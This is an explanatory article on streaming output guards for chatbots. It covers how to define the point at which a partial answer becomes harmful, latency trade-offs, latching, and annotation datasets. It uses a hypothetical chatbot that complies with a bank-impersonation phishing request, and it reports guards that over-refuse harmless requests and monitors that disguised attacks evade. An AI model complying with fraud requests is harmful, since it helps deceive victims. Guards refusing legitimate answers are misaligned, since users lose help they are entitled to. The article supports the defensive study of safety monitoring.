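# At what point an incomplete AI response becomes harmful

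## Why harm has to be judged before an answer is finished

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write their answers one small piece at a time, and most chat products display each piece as soon as it is written. The companies that run these products also check answers against a safety policy, which prohibits content such as help with fraud or instructions for building weapons. Checking is easiest once an answer is finished, but by then the reader has already read it. To keep harmful text off the screen, companies have to check answers while they are still being written, which requires deciding at what point an unfinished answer becomes harmful.

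### How the text reaches the reader

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce the next one, the model takes the user's request and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and draws one. It appends that token and repeats. If $x$ is the request and $y_t$ the token at position $t$, then

$$y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

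so each token depends on what stands before it and on nothing that comes after. The text up to a given position is a prefix. Because the draw is usually random, the same prefix can grow into different answers on different runs.

Developers who call a model through OpenAI's API receive the whole output at once by default. If they turn on streaming, they can print the beginning while the model is still producing the rest. OpenAI warns in *Streaming API responses* that partial answers may be harder to evaluate, and that its moderation scores arrive only once the full output is available.

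### A ten-sentence answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a message that impersonates a bank, and the chatbot complies. Its answer has ten sentences, each serving a different purpose.

| Sentence | Function |
|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the request |
| 2 | Gives a caveat |
| 3–4 | Describe this sort of fraud in general terms |
| 5 | Announces a draft |
| 6 | Greets the recipient |
| 7 | Makes the false claim |
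| 8 | Asks for the password |
| 9 | Adds urgency |
| 10 | Signs off |

The finished answer is clearly unsafe. A single verdict on a complete text is a response-level label, and it doesn't show which of the ten sentences made the answer harmful. Sentences 1 to 4 could open a bank's own page on fraud awareness. Sentence 6 is a greeting. Even in sentence 8, most of the harm comes from the false claim just before it, since legitimate websites routinely ask for passwords. The onset is the first position at which the text written so far counts as harmful under the policy. It could reasonably be placed at sentence 5, 7 or 8, and the definitions in use disagree about which is right.

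Real harmful answers also mix harmful and harmless sentences. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, had a language model label every sentence in 12,677 harmful answers to harmful requests. It marked 46% of the sentences as harmful.

### Holding back, withdrawing, or checking on the way

A guard is a classifier that checks whether a model's output breaks the policy. In Li and colleagues' terms, full detection means checking the complete answer, and partial detection means checking it midway with the power to cut it off. A provider that uses full detection must also choose whether to show the text before or after the verdict, so providers have three options in all.

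If the ten-sentence bank answer has 20 tokens per sentence and the model writes 40 tokens a second, the full answer takes five seconds and sentence 8 is complete after four.

If the provider holds back the whole answer, the reader sees an empty screen for those five seconds and then for as long as the guard needs. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, measured 36 milliseconds per check for their own guard, so nearly all of the delay is time the model spends writing. Longer answers therefore mean longer waits, and an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 50 seconds. The benefit is that the reader sees nothing harmful unless the guard misjudges the finished text. OpenAI's Guardrails software works this way by default, and OpenAI recommends it where compliance is critical (*Streaming vs Blocking*).

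Showing the text first and checking it afterwards removes the delay, but the reader then has the password request from the fourth second and the complete message from the fifth, before the guard has started. The provider can remove the answer from the screen, but the reader may already have copied it. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls the interval before the verdict an "exposure window". Measured in text, exposure is the harmful material the reader sees between the onset and the moment the stream stops. OpenAI advises developers to review its moderation results before they show any output, but developers who stream cannot do this with those scores alone, because the scores arrive at the end.

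The remaining option is to check prefixes as they appear, and the large cloud services offer both a cautious and a fast way to do it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous mode, the default, which buffers one or more chunks of text and scans them before release. Its asynchronous mode sends each chunk immediately and scans it in the background, so inappropriate text can reach the user before the scan finishes. Microsoft offers the same two modes and, according to *Content filtering*, sends the stop signal in asynchronous mode within about 1,000 characters of the violation. At roughly four characters per token, the whole bank answer is about 800 characters long, so a filter could meet Microsoft's guarantee and still let the entire answer through.

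Buffering can add little delay if the guard works while the model writes. In Yu and colleagues' system, the model writes each sentence into a hidden buffer while the guard judges the text up to the previous one, and the reader sees only sentences that have passed. They estimated the delay by replaying test answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks. Pausing the model for each of the 16 checks added 576 milliseconds in total. Running the checks in parallel added only the 36 milliseconds of the final check, at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. At those speeds a ten-token chunk takes at least 62.5 milliseconds to write, so the guard finishes each check before the next chunk is ready. At 320 tokens a second the guard fell slightly behind, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. The reader also waits for the first sentence to be written and checked, which takes about half a second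 on the bank answer's timing.

Holding back an answer and checking it along the way are two ends of one scale. For an answer of $T$ tokens, a provider can call the guard only at $T$, at every position from 1 to $T$, or at sentence ends in between. More frequent checks give earlier verdicts, but the guard has less context for those verdicts and the checks require more computation. A guard that writes its verdict as text has to process the answer again at each check. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) simulated this by resubmitting the growing answer after every 32 tokens. At that interval, a 320-token answer requires ten submissions containing a total of 1,760 tokens of answer text, and this total grows with the square of the answer's length.

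Guards built for streaming avoid rereading the answer for each check. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) replaces the written verdict with a small linear layer that turns the guard's internal state at each token into a probability of "unsafe". That state depends only on the request and the text up to that token, so a single pass over the answer yields a verdict for every prefix. Checking at every token now takes little compute, but making the verdicts accurate is harder.

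### The errors a guard can make

A guard makes a false positive when it flags or stops a harmless answer, and a false negative when it lets a harmful answer run to its end without a flag. Both errors also occur with finished texts. OpenAI notes, for example, that a refusal can trigger its moderation model just by discussing the harmful thing it refuses. Missing text makes both errors more likely. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a streaming guard that blocks an answer at the word "overdose" when the answer is about preventing one. It also describes the reverse, in which harmful intent is hidden among innocuous words and no single token reveals it.

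When an answer is streamed, a guard can also stop a harmful answer too early or too late. For the bank answer, stopping after sentence 3 is too early, and stopping after sentence 9 is too late because the reader has already seen the false claim and the password request.

The early stop can be an error even though the answer was going to turn out badly, because the guard's decision at sentence 3 depends only on the request and three sentences. Suppose that on another run the model writes the same three sentences and then explains how to recognise and report such messages. The guard, given identical input, stops that answer too. Every premature stop on a harmful answer is therefore also a false positive on any harmless answer that begins the same way, and how much this matters depends on how often such answers occur. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) treats the rest of a stopped answer as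 effectively harmful, because the stop is final and the reader never receives the rest. A decision to continue can be revised, since a guard that lets sentence 7 pass can still stop the answer at sentence 8, though by then the reader may have seen the false claim.

Common measures of timeliness do not capture this error. Kavumba and colleagues count a stop as on time if it comes by the end of the sentence that human annotators marked as the first unsafe one, as late if it comes afterwards, and as a miss if it never comes. A stop on the first word of the bank answer would therefore count as on time. Yu and colleagues report that their guard catches 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, which for the bank answer would mean judging it from only a restated request and a caveat. Both papers also report how often their guards flag harmless answers (7.41% on average for Yu and colleagues).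 This rate reveals whether a guard flags answers too readily only to the extent that the harmless answers in the test open like the harmful ones.

### Why training on finished answers is not enough

The obvious way to get a guard for prefixes is to run one built for finished answers early. Li and colleagues tested how well this works by training four classifiers on complete answers and scoring each of them twice, once on complete answers and once on the growing text, with a verdict at every token. In the second test, an answer counted as harmful once the number of flagged positions reached a threshold between 1 and 10, which they tuned for each guard on separate data. Their main score, macro F1, runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of two scores, one for harmful answers and one for harmless answers. Each combines the share of such answers that the guard identifies with the share of its verdicts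 of that kind that are correct.

| Guard (parameters) | Macro F1, finished → growing text | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (0.4 billion) | 96.4 → 93.2 | 3% → 9% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 95.7 → 88.8 | 3% → 12% | 5% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 98.2 → 87.8 | 2% → 21% | 2% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 92.8 → 78.6 | 7% → 37% | 8% → 2% |

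The largest guard went from flagging one harmless answer in fifteen to more than one in three. It was also the weakest of the four on finished answers, which is odd for its size, so the exact drop in its performance may not be reliable. Performance fell in every row, mostly because of false positives.

Part of the cause is unfamiliar input. A guard trained only on complete texts treats a fragment as if it were complete. If the bank answer really ended after sentence 5, it would announce a draft and never give one, which would be a strange text to judge. Repetition probably matters as well. A guard that judges only the finished answer has one chance to be wrong, but a guard that judges the bank answer after each of its 200 tokens has 200. If each verdict on a harmless text had an independent 1% chance of being a false alarm, and one alarm were enough to stop the stream, 87% of harmless answers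 of that length would be cut off. The real rate is much lower, because verdicts on neighbouring prefixes are far from independent and the thresholds absorb some stray alarms, but repetition still raises it. Repetition also gives the guard more chances to catch a harmful answer, which would explain why the two larger guards missed fewer.

Training on prefixes fixes much of this problem. Li and colleagues built a guard from the same 7-billion-parameter model but trained it with a label for each token as well as for the whole answer. It scored 97.5 on growing text, compared with 78.6 for the ordinary guard. Their test answers came from the same collection as their training answers, which inflates the score. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, which covers a wider set of public benchmarks, the streaming guards score about two points lower than the guards for finished answers. The streaming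 guards also have a different design, so the missing ending does not account for the whole gap.

Yu and colleagues found that a guard trained only on complete conversations was too slow to flag harm, whereas Li and colleagues' guards had mostly been too quick. On WildGuardTest, a public set of test answers, the guard caught 61.3% of harmful answers within their first two sentences. Adding partial conversations to the training raised that to 88.7% and moved the average first flag from about the ninth sentence to between the second and the third. Part of the difference between the two studies may be that Yu and colleagues' guard judges each sentence rather than each token, which gives it far fewer chances for a false alarm. But they give no false positive rate for the slower guard in this comparison, so it is unknown whether flagging harm sooner also meant flagging more harmless answers.

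Even a guard model built to check answers as they stream can flag too much. Wang and colleagues compared the smallest Qwen3Guard models, at 0.6 billion parameters. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the streaming version led to needless refusals in 28.4% of cases, against 17.1% for the version that reads the request and the finished answer. On disguised harmful requests, where one would expect missing context to hurt, the streaming version did better, with 17.2% of attacks succeeding against 30.3%. Its main problem therefore seems to be that it flags too readily, not that it misses harm. The 8-billion-parameter streaming guard reduced needless refusals to 11.4%, but let more attacks through (24.0%) than the smaller one.

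Training cannot teach a guard to predict the ending when the same words can lead to either a harmful or a harmless one. After sentence 4 of the bank answer, a guard can only estimate how likely the harmful ending is. Whether likely harm already counts as harm depends on how one defines the onset of harm.

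## Four definitions of the point at which text becomes harmful

Someone could judge whether the first four sentences of the bank answer are harmful by how the answer ended, the words on the screen, the endings the model might still write, or what the reader can now do. Each gives a different definition of harm, and applying them to the bank answer gives different results starting with its first word.

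### The definitions as rules

Let $H(x, y)$ be the verdict on a finished answer $y$ to a request $x$, where 1 means unsafe and 0 means safe. The answer has $T$ tokens, and $y_{\le t}$ is its prefix up to position $t$.

The final-answer definition gives every prefix the verdict of the answer it came from:

$$h_{\text{final}}(t) = H(x, y_{\le T}) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

*Constitutional Classifiers* uses this as a training target. Its output classifier scores each prefix, and the training loss compares each score with the label of the full sequence.

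The text-so-far definition applies the policy to what the model has already written:

$$h_{\text{text}}(t) = U(x, y_{\le t}),$$

where $U$ is 1 if the prefix already breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The onset is the first position at which $U$ is 1. The request stays in the formula because the same words can answer very different questions. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives the example of an answer that opens by promising a recipe, which is harmless or not depending on what the user asked for.

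$U$ evaluates the whole prefix, not just its latest word. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's Sing Team, explains that a single token has no stable label of its own because harm often comes from how words combine.

Yu and colleagues label a prefix unsafe if it already contains clear harmful help. They use a third label, uncertain, if it contains signs of risk but the evidence is incomplete. In their streaming tests, they mainly counted uncertain prefixes as unsafe. Doing the same with the bank answer would probably move the stop from sentence 7 or 8 back to sentence 5, which announces the draft.

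The future-risk definition scores a prefix by the endings it is likely to have:

$$h_{\text{future}}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim q(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[H(x, y_{\le t} \,\Vert\, c)\big].$$

Here $c$ is a continuation, $q$ is the distribution of plausible continuations, and $\Vert$ joins the two pieces of text. If a model finished the same fragment 100 times and 90 of the results were unsafe, the future risk would be about 0.9. Kavumba and colleagues train their guard to predict this quantity, except that their judge can also give scores between 0 and 1.

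The uplift definition compares what a reader can do with the text and without it. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, give a formula for the case where the harm consists in learning the answer to a forbidden question. If $p_0$ is the reader's belief in the correct answer beforehand and $p_t$ the belief after reading the prefix, then

$$h_{\text{uplift}}(t) = p_t \log \frac{p_t}{p_0}.$$

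Glukhov and colleagues compute this for whole exchanges, using a language model in place of the reader and multiple-choice questions to provide the answers. Applying it to a prefix only requires cutting the text short. The logarithm measures how much the belief has grown, and the factor $p_t$ lowers the score when the reader is still almost certainly wrong. A belief that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and one that rises from 0.001 to 0.009 both grow ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first scores 1.98 and the second 0.02.

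The formula doesn't apply directly to the bank answer, because a fraudulent message isn't the answer to a question with one correct option. We can apply it more loosely by defining uplift as how much of a usable message the reader has. The table shows the results for all four definitions, using invented numbers in the last two columns.

| After sentence | Final-answer | Text-so-far | Future risk | Share of final uplift |
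|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (restates the request) | unsafe | safe | 0.30 | 0% |
| 2 (caveat) | unsafe | safe | 0.20 | 0% |
| 4 (general description) | unsafe | safe | 0.20 | 0% |
| 5 (announces a draft) | unsafe | safe | 0.90 | 0% |
| 6 (greeting) | unsafe | safe | 0.93 | 0% |
| 7 (false claim) | unsafe | depends on the policy | 0.97 | 40% |
| 8 (password request) | unsafe | unsafe | 0.99 | 85% |
| 9 (urgency) | unsafe | unsafe | 0.99 | 95% |
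| 10 (sign-off) | unsafe | unsafe | 1.00 | 100% |

The text-so-far onset falls at sentence 7 if the policy prohibits impersonating a bank, and at sentence 8 if it only prohibits tricking people out of their passwords. Future risk jumps at sentence 5, although the reader has not yet received anything useful to a fraudster. The first three columns must agree at the end of the answer, because no continuations remain. Uplift can still differ, because a fraudster who already has a better message gains nothing from this one.

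The definitions differ more on the bank answer than on most test material. In the main training corpus of *HaloGuard 2.0*, only 2.2% of unsafe answers have any safe text before the harm. Kavumba and colleagues report that annotators marked the first sentence in 91% of the unsafe answers used to measure timing. On data like that, final-answer and text-so-far labels are nearly identical, so a guard can score well whichever of the two it has learned.

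### Where each definition goes wrong

Kavumba and colleagues object that copying an answer's final label back to its earlier words marks words such as "I", "The" and "This" as unsafe whenever they open an unsafe answer. The label is wrong as a description of the word, but it does less damage in training than one might expect, because the same word also opens safe answers. If 3 in 100 training answers that begin with "The" are harmful, a classifier that has seen only that word minimises its loss by predicting 0.03, which is close to the risk that the answer will become harmful.

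The score depends on how common harmful answers are in the training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes generating both harmful and harmless outputs for each synthetic request, so harmful answers are presumably far more common there than in ordinary traffic. A score learned from this data would be too high for ordinary users unless the provider corrected for the difference. Under the text-so-far definition, "The" is safe, and it also gives the reader no uplift.

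The final-answer definition works less well for an answer that refuses and then complies, because it counts the refusal as unsafe even though providers want models to refuse harmful requests. *HaloGuard 2.0* places the onset where the harmful procedure begins and labels the refusal before it safe. About 7% of the answers in its main training corpus (33,431 of 478,532) partly refuse and partly comply. The future-risk definition handles such answers less well than the text-so-far definition does, because most answers that begin with a refusal never comply. The forecast risk is therefore low after the first sentence and rises only when the model changes course, which may be a few words before the procedure.

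The ranking reverses when someone asks for help replying to a racist post and the answer quotes the post before rebutting it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) distinguishes using words to assert something from mentioning them to discuss or refute them. Classifiers that confuse the two can flag people who are arguing against hate.

Even a classifier that understands the distinction may misjudge a stream, because the words that signal it may not have been generated yet. If the quotation comes first, the text so far is a hateful statement. The final-answer definition gets this case right, since the finished answer is a rebuttal and every prefix gets the same label as the finished answer. Future risk should also be low, because the user asked for a rebuttal and the model will probably write one. The uplift definition gives the right result too, since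 there is no uplift at any point. But it does so for the wrong reason, because there would be no uplift even if the model endorsed the post.

This case also shows an ambiguity in how researchers apply the text-so-far definition. *HaloGuard 2.0* labels every token of a safe answer safe (0), and every token of an unsafe answer unsafe (1) from the onset. A quotation is therefore labelled 0 if the answer goes on to rebut it, but 1 if the answer goes on to endorse it and the onset is at the quotation. The annotator chooses the label after seeing the ending, which the guard hasn't seen. The same problem arises with "The", but much more often.

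The remaining hard case is a response to a harmful request that opens with text that looks harmless. Kavumba and colleagues use the example of an answer that announces the first step of making a bomb but stops before describing it. The answer is safe if judged only on the text so far, but their own measure classes it as high-risk if the likely continuations are harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives a very similar example about synthesising a compound and notes that the text could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure.

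Both descriptions can be correct, because they may be about different models. Such openings have a low future risk when the model almost always turns them into a safety lecture, and a high one when the model has no safety training. Kavumba and colleagues draw continuations from several models to depend less on any single one, and they warn against continuation models that refuse too often or that make every generic opening look dangerous. The text-so-far definition can be applied with only a policy, a request and a text, while future risk also depends on the model that continues the text, and uplift depends on who reads it.

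### Latching

Latching is the rule that a prefix, once unsafe, stays unsafe however the answer continues. For any of the four scores it amounts to taking the running maximum:

$$h_{\text{latched}}(t) = \max_{s \le t} h(s).$$

The argument for this definition is that a provider can't take back what the reader has seen. Once someone has read sentence 8 of the bank answer, a polite sign-off in sentence 10 doesn't undo that, so a score that returned to safe at sentence 10 would be misleading. A guard that has stopped the stream doesn't receive the later text anyway.

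*Kelp* (2025) trains its guard on the assumption that a harmful answer starts safe, turns harmful, and then stays harmful. The guard has to learn from labels on finished answers, but it is meant to halt a response as soon as harmful content appears. The training loss therefore penalises any fall in the harm score from one token to the next and pushes the earliest tokens towards "benign".

But an irreversible stop doesn't make the meaning of a text irreversible. Latching labels is harmless only if no ending can redeem an unsafe prefix:

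$$U(x, y_{\le t}) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; H(x, y_{\le t} \,\Vert\, c) = 1 \quad \text{for every continuation } c.$$

The quoted post does not meet this condition, because the quotation alone may violate the policy but the quotation with its rebuttal does not. If a latched guard cuts the stream after the quotation, it does some damage itself by leaving the reader with the hateful statement and without the rebuttal.

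Annotation procedures can hide such reversals. *SingProbe Technical Report* finds the onset in an unsafe answer by having a language model judge longer and longer prefixes and stop at the first unsafe one, so the procedure never checks whether the next sentence would change the verdict. Yu and colleagues do check, but they treat an unsafe prefix followed by a safe one as an inconsistency, and they keep the later label only if they correct the earlier one. For a quotation followed by a rebuttal, this correction would label the quotation safe. That label is reasonable given the whole answer, but a guard that sees only the quotation could not reach it.

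A disclaimer doesn't have the same power as a rebuttal. Suppose the bank answer had an eleventh sentence warning that messages like this one are criminal. The fraudster can delete the warning and send the rest. Later text can change what an answer asserts, but it rarely takes back what the reader has gained, so latching suits uplift much better than it suits offensive speech. (There are exceptions. A later sentence might convince the reader that an earlier, correct instruction was wrong, and then the uplift would fall.)

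Latching fits future risk worst of all. If $q$ matches the model that is writing, the forecast after the next token must on average equal the forecast now:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_{\text{future}}(t+1) \mid x, y_{\le t}\big] = h_{\text{future}}(t).$$

This follows from averaging over the possible next tokens. A forecast that can rise must therefore also be able to fall, but the running maximum records only the rises. A perfectly calibrated guard that ends the stream whenever the forecast reaches exactly 0.8 will stop one harmless answer for every four harmful ones. A provider may accept that error rate, but the stopped prefixes were still only 80% likely to end in harm.

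One way to avoid this problem is to delay the stop. If the provider holds back a sentence or two, the guard can check whether a rebuttal follows the quotation before the user sees any of that text. Yu and colleagues' "uncertain" label allows for this, because a system can respond to it by continuing to monitor the text. The method fails if the rebuttal comes after the held-back sentences.

### Harms that build up at different speeds

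Safety policies usually sort harms by subject. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, for example, lists eight categories for answers, including violence, sexual content, personal information and copyright. For finding the point at which a response becomes harmful, it helps more to know how much text it takes to cause a harm. The groups below divide harms on that basis for analysis. They cut across the policy subjects, and the boundaries between them are loose.

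Some harms take only a few words. A slur is one word, and a private address takes perhaps ten tokens. The text-so-far definition locates these harms precisely, but a guard that reacts to displayed text acts after the harm is done and can only prevent a repetition. To prevent the first occurrence, either the provider has to hold the text back until the guard has checked it, or the guard has to predict what is coming.

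Guards that wait for evidence to accumulate also miss very short harmful answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* requires its English guard to be able to flag a harmful answer of one to three tokens. The guard stops if a single token reaches a probability of 0.975, a threshold meant for very short harmful answers, or if two consecutive tokens reach 0.70, which is meant for gradual drift.

Under the uplift definition, an address counts as harmful because it lets the reader find someone, but a slur does not, because it insults without enabling anything. *HaloGuard 2.0* follows this reasoning in both its policy, which treats a rude answer with no harmful uplift as safe, and its evaluation, which leaves out a benchmark of insults and slurs. The policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explicitly covers insults and hate speech. The same slur therefore has an onset under one policy and none under the other,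 and more careful annotation cannot resolve the disagreement.

Each sentence in a set of instructions adds to the text's potential for harm, and no single sentence turns a harmless text into a dangerous one. The point at which the text becomes harmful is therefore a threshold that somebody chose, and it is less informative than a curve showing how the potential for harm rises through the text. The rise may be uneven. The first nine steps of a ten-step procedure may be nearly useless to a beginner who can't guess the tenth, while an expert may have needed only the third.

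The accumulation can also continue across several answers. Glukhov and colleagues argue that judging outputs individually as permissible or impermissible misses harm that a person assembles from several acceptable ones. None of the four formulas captures this if $y$ is a single answer. The uplift formula extends most naturally, since the reader's starting belief $p_0$ can be the belief from before the whole conversation.

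Other harms depend on context, so the same words can be harmful in one setting and harmless in another. The quoted post is an example, as is the greeting in sentence 6, which matters only because of what follows it. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) studies an analogous case in video, where every frame of a clip is innocuous and the harm lies entirely in the order of the frames. It proves that a filter cannot detect such harm if it scores frames separately or as an unordered collection.

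That proof applies to a guard that scores each sentence in isolation, but not to one that processes a prefix from left to right, because the order is part of its input. Even the left-to-right guard lacks the context that hasn't arrived yet, and for this group of harms that context can reverse the verdict. The text-so-far definition is least stable in these cases, and latching causes the most problems.

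Most real answers fit more than one group. For example, the harm in the bank message accumulates from sentence 7 to sentence 9, but the whole message would be acceptable in a staff training exercise about fraud.

### Which definition for which purpose

The final-answer definition is enough for auditing stored conversations or deciding which finished answers belong in a training set. These tasks don't require knowing where the harm began, and judging each answer once takes little work. The definition becomes misleading when someone reads labels copied from the finished answer as facts about its opening words.

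Measuring whether a guard stopped in time requires knowing where the text became harmful, and only the text-so-far definition gives that position directly. It also identifies which displayed sentences were harmful. Annotators can apply it without knowing which model wrote the answer, but they need a clear policy and an agreed way to treat quotations.

Future risk is the relevant quantity for deciding whether to stop, because that decision concerns text that has not been written yet. Stopping the bank answer at sentence 5 keeps the entire message from the reader. On the invented numbers, however, one in ten answers stopped at that point would have been harmless, so a provider would have to weigh the harm prevented against the harmless answers lost. Uplift is the better guide to how much weight to give that harm, because leaking a greeting is less serious than leaking working instructions.

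Labellers can also use one definition to check another. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a labelling method that marks a token unsafe only if two conditions hold. At least 85% of sampled continuations must be unsafe or controversial, and a second model, told to ignore what might come next, must find the existing text unsafe. Continuations alone could overstate the risk, since a model may produce harmful endings even after an innocent token. On the bank answer, sentence 5 would meet the first condition but not the second, so the boundary would fall at sentence 7 or 8.

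In principle, the continuation test adds little once the text contains a violation that no ending can undo, because every continuation is unsafe. It matters more for the quoted post, which the second model might flag even though most continuations would contain the rebuttal. The resulting labels are close to text-so-far labels, with some protection against mislabeling quotations. The method then latches the labels, so every token after the boundary is also labeled unsafe.

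Training a guard on one definition and scoring it on another causes problems. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), human annotators marked the tokens with explicitly risky content in 300 answers, chosen because the unsafe passages were easy to locate. The first marked token counted as the onset. Two guards trained on token labels, the 8-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard and Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter guard, tended to fire before that token. *NExT-Guard* interprets this as premature stopping, consistent with overreacting to keywords.

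That may well be right, and since Qwen3Guard's labels judge only the text so far, firing early looks like a fault by its own standard. But timing alone can't settle the question, because a guard that forecasts well would also fire early. Testing the guard on harmless answers with the same openings can settle it. The benchmark in the *SingProbe Technical Report* includes some answers of this kind, in which a model takes a safe opening from an existing answer and continues it safely, and the guard should not fire at any point. A guard that stopped the bank answer at sentence 5 would fail that test on every harmless continuation, even if nine out of ten such openings led to a fraudulent message.

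## Marking the first harmful passage directly

To train a guard on the text-so-far definition, someone has to mark where each harmful answer starts to break the policy. Annotators did this for online comments before anyone did it for chatbots. In *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) asked new raters, up to seven per comment, to highlight the words responsible for the toxicity of about 10,600 comments that earlier raters had judged toxic. A character counted as toxic if most of a comment's raters had highlighted it. *HateXplain* (2020) used a similar method on posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Researchers still use the *HateXplain* collection, partly because few benchmarks for subjective judgements include word-by-word explanations, as *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) notes.

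Pavlopoulos and colleagues hoped that automatic highlighting would one day help human moderators find the offending part of a comment quickly. Timing didn't matter, since a moderator would have the whole comment. The comments were short, at about 200 characters, and most of the highlighted passages were single words such as "idiot". The first highlighted character could mark where harm begins, but only for the kind of harm the raters were looking for. One comment in the test set calls for giving weapons to the opposition and overthrowing a "jerk", but only "jerk" is highlighted. That fits the task's definition of toxic as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Under a policy against inciting violence, the harm would begin earlier in the sentence.

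Much of what a model learns from such highlights is vocabulary. In *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) tested a language model on toxic posts from *HateXplain*. It scored 74.9 out of 100 after training on the same collection, but 42.7 after training on the other of the two collections. The best of four ready-made lists of abusive words scored 47.4. Some toxic comments had no highlights (6% of the training comments from Pavlopoulos and colleagues), either because the raters chose different words or because no particular word made the comment toxic. The bank answer would probably have none either, since a fraudulent message can be polite. *AEGIS* (2026) continues the approach with separate labels for the beginning and the inside of an offensive passage, at two levels of severity.

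### Words

Li and colleagues wanted to label individual words in chatbot answers, which are much longer than comments, without using human annotators. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 requests with their answers, of which 12,837 are harmful. A language model splits each answer into sentences and labels each sentence harmful or harmless. A part-of-speech tagger then identifies the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences. These words are labeled harmful, and all other words are labeled harmless.

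The sentence labels partly determine where a response becomes harmful. The labelling model's instructions are to mark sentences that are "harmful or sensitive", and their example of a harmful sentence only announces detailed instructions. The first harmful words in the bank answer would therefore probably be in sentence 5, which announces the draft.

Before they tag any words, Li and colleagues discard harmful answers with no sentence labelled harmful and harmless answers with at least one. They started with 14,064 harmful and 29,564 harmless answers and kept 12,837 and 16,245. The paper mentions no other filter, so the labelling model seems to have found a harmful sentence in as many as 45% of the harmless answers. Many of those labels must have been mistakes, and discarding them makes the data cleaner. But a rebuttal that quotes a racist post is also a harmless answer with an alarming sentence,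 and a guard trained on FineHarm gets few examples of that kind. The 9% of harmful answers that were dropped may include some whose harm builds up without any one sentence being harmful.

Li and colleagues had tried two more direct ways of finding harmful words and rejected both. One compared a safety-trained model with its uncensored version. They fed each harmful answer to both models and marked the tokens whose probabilities differed greatly between the two, with a cutoff of 0.5. This method finds where safety training changes the wording, which may not be where the harm is. The difference is probably largest at the start of an answer, where one model would refuse and the other would agree.

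The other method used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to make the answer harmless by deleting as few words as possible. The deleted words were then labeled harmful. Often more than one deletion would work. For example, removing either the verb or the noun would make a request for a password harmless, so the label depends on which word the model happened to delete.

After examining the results by hand, Li and colleagues found neither method reliable enough. They also trained a guard with 1.5 billion parameters on each kind of label. Macro F1 was 89.9 with labels from the two-model comparison, 92.8 with the deletion labels and 97.9 with the part-of-speech labels. The guard trained on comparison labels flagged 17% of harmless answers, and the one trained on deletion labels missed 9% of harmful ones. Because these scores only measure verdicts on whole answers, they show that the nouns, verbs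 and adjectives of harmful sentences are a good training signal for telling harmful answers from harmless ones, but not that the harm is in those words.

Labeling words as harmful by their part of speech can miss words that matter. Many tagging schemes put numbers in a separate class, so in a dangerous recipe the word "add" could be labeled harmful and the quantity harmless, although the quantity may be exactly what the reader lacks. The labels also leave out negations and pronouns, yet replacing "never" with "always" can turn a warning into advice, and an attack on a group may depend on the word "they". Meanwhile, harmless words get labeled harmful when they appear alongside harmful ones. If the bank answer's request for a password mentions a "customer", that word gets the same label as "password".

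Li and colleagues describe an answer that condemns poaching and then, after the word "However", offers a guide. They observe that their guard attends to such cues, but their labels can never mark a conjunction as harmful. They acknowledge that the method may miss semantic and pragmatic factors.

The labels also alternate within harmful sentences. In harmful answers to harmful requests, 46.0% of the sentences and 32.8% of the words are labeled harmful, so if harmful sentences are about as long as the others, roughly seven in ten words in them carry the label. Every "the" and "of" is left unlabeled, so there is no single boundary for a guard to detect. Li and colleagues' guard instead counts harmful tokens and stops the answer when the count reaches a fixed number, which was four in their main results.

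### Sentences

A sentence is long enough to contain a claim or a request, so judging a sentence makes more sense than judging a single noun. Yu and colleagues built their dataset, StreamSafe, at the sentence level. It contains about 62,000 labelled conversations, of which 8,900 are complete and the rest break off partway through the answer. They had language models write both safe and unsafe answers to simulated harmful requests, and added conversations from Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset. They divided the conversations into training, validation and test sets before cutting them up, so that fragments of one answer could not end up in both training and test data.

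The "sentences" can be fragments because the program that splits the answers cuts at commas as well as full stops. It also splits decimal numbers and web addresses, so "3.5" becomes two pieces.

To decide where an unsafe answer should break off, the program uses an annotation that identifies the first sentence with unsafe evidence. Suppose the answer has $L$ pieces and $m$ of them come before that sentence. The program makes up to two safe examples, one that ends just before the harm, at piece $m$, and a shorter one of random length. It makes unsafe examples that end at pieces

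$$m+1,\ \dots,\ \min(m+3,\ L-2), \quad \text{and at } L.$$

If each sentence of the bank answer is one piece and the annotation marks the false claim in sentence 7, then $m = 6$ and $L = 10$. The safe examples end at sentence 6 and at a random sentence from 1 to 5, and the unsafe ones end at sentences 7, 8 and 10. The sampling is therefore densest around the onset, where the guard has to switch from safe to unsafe. The program takes only one early prefix and the complete text from a safe answer.

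This procedure can't account for the whole dataset. It yields at most five partial conversations for each complete one, but the training set has seven. Yu and colleagues may have run it more than once on some answers.

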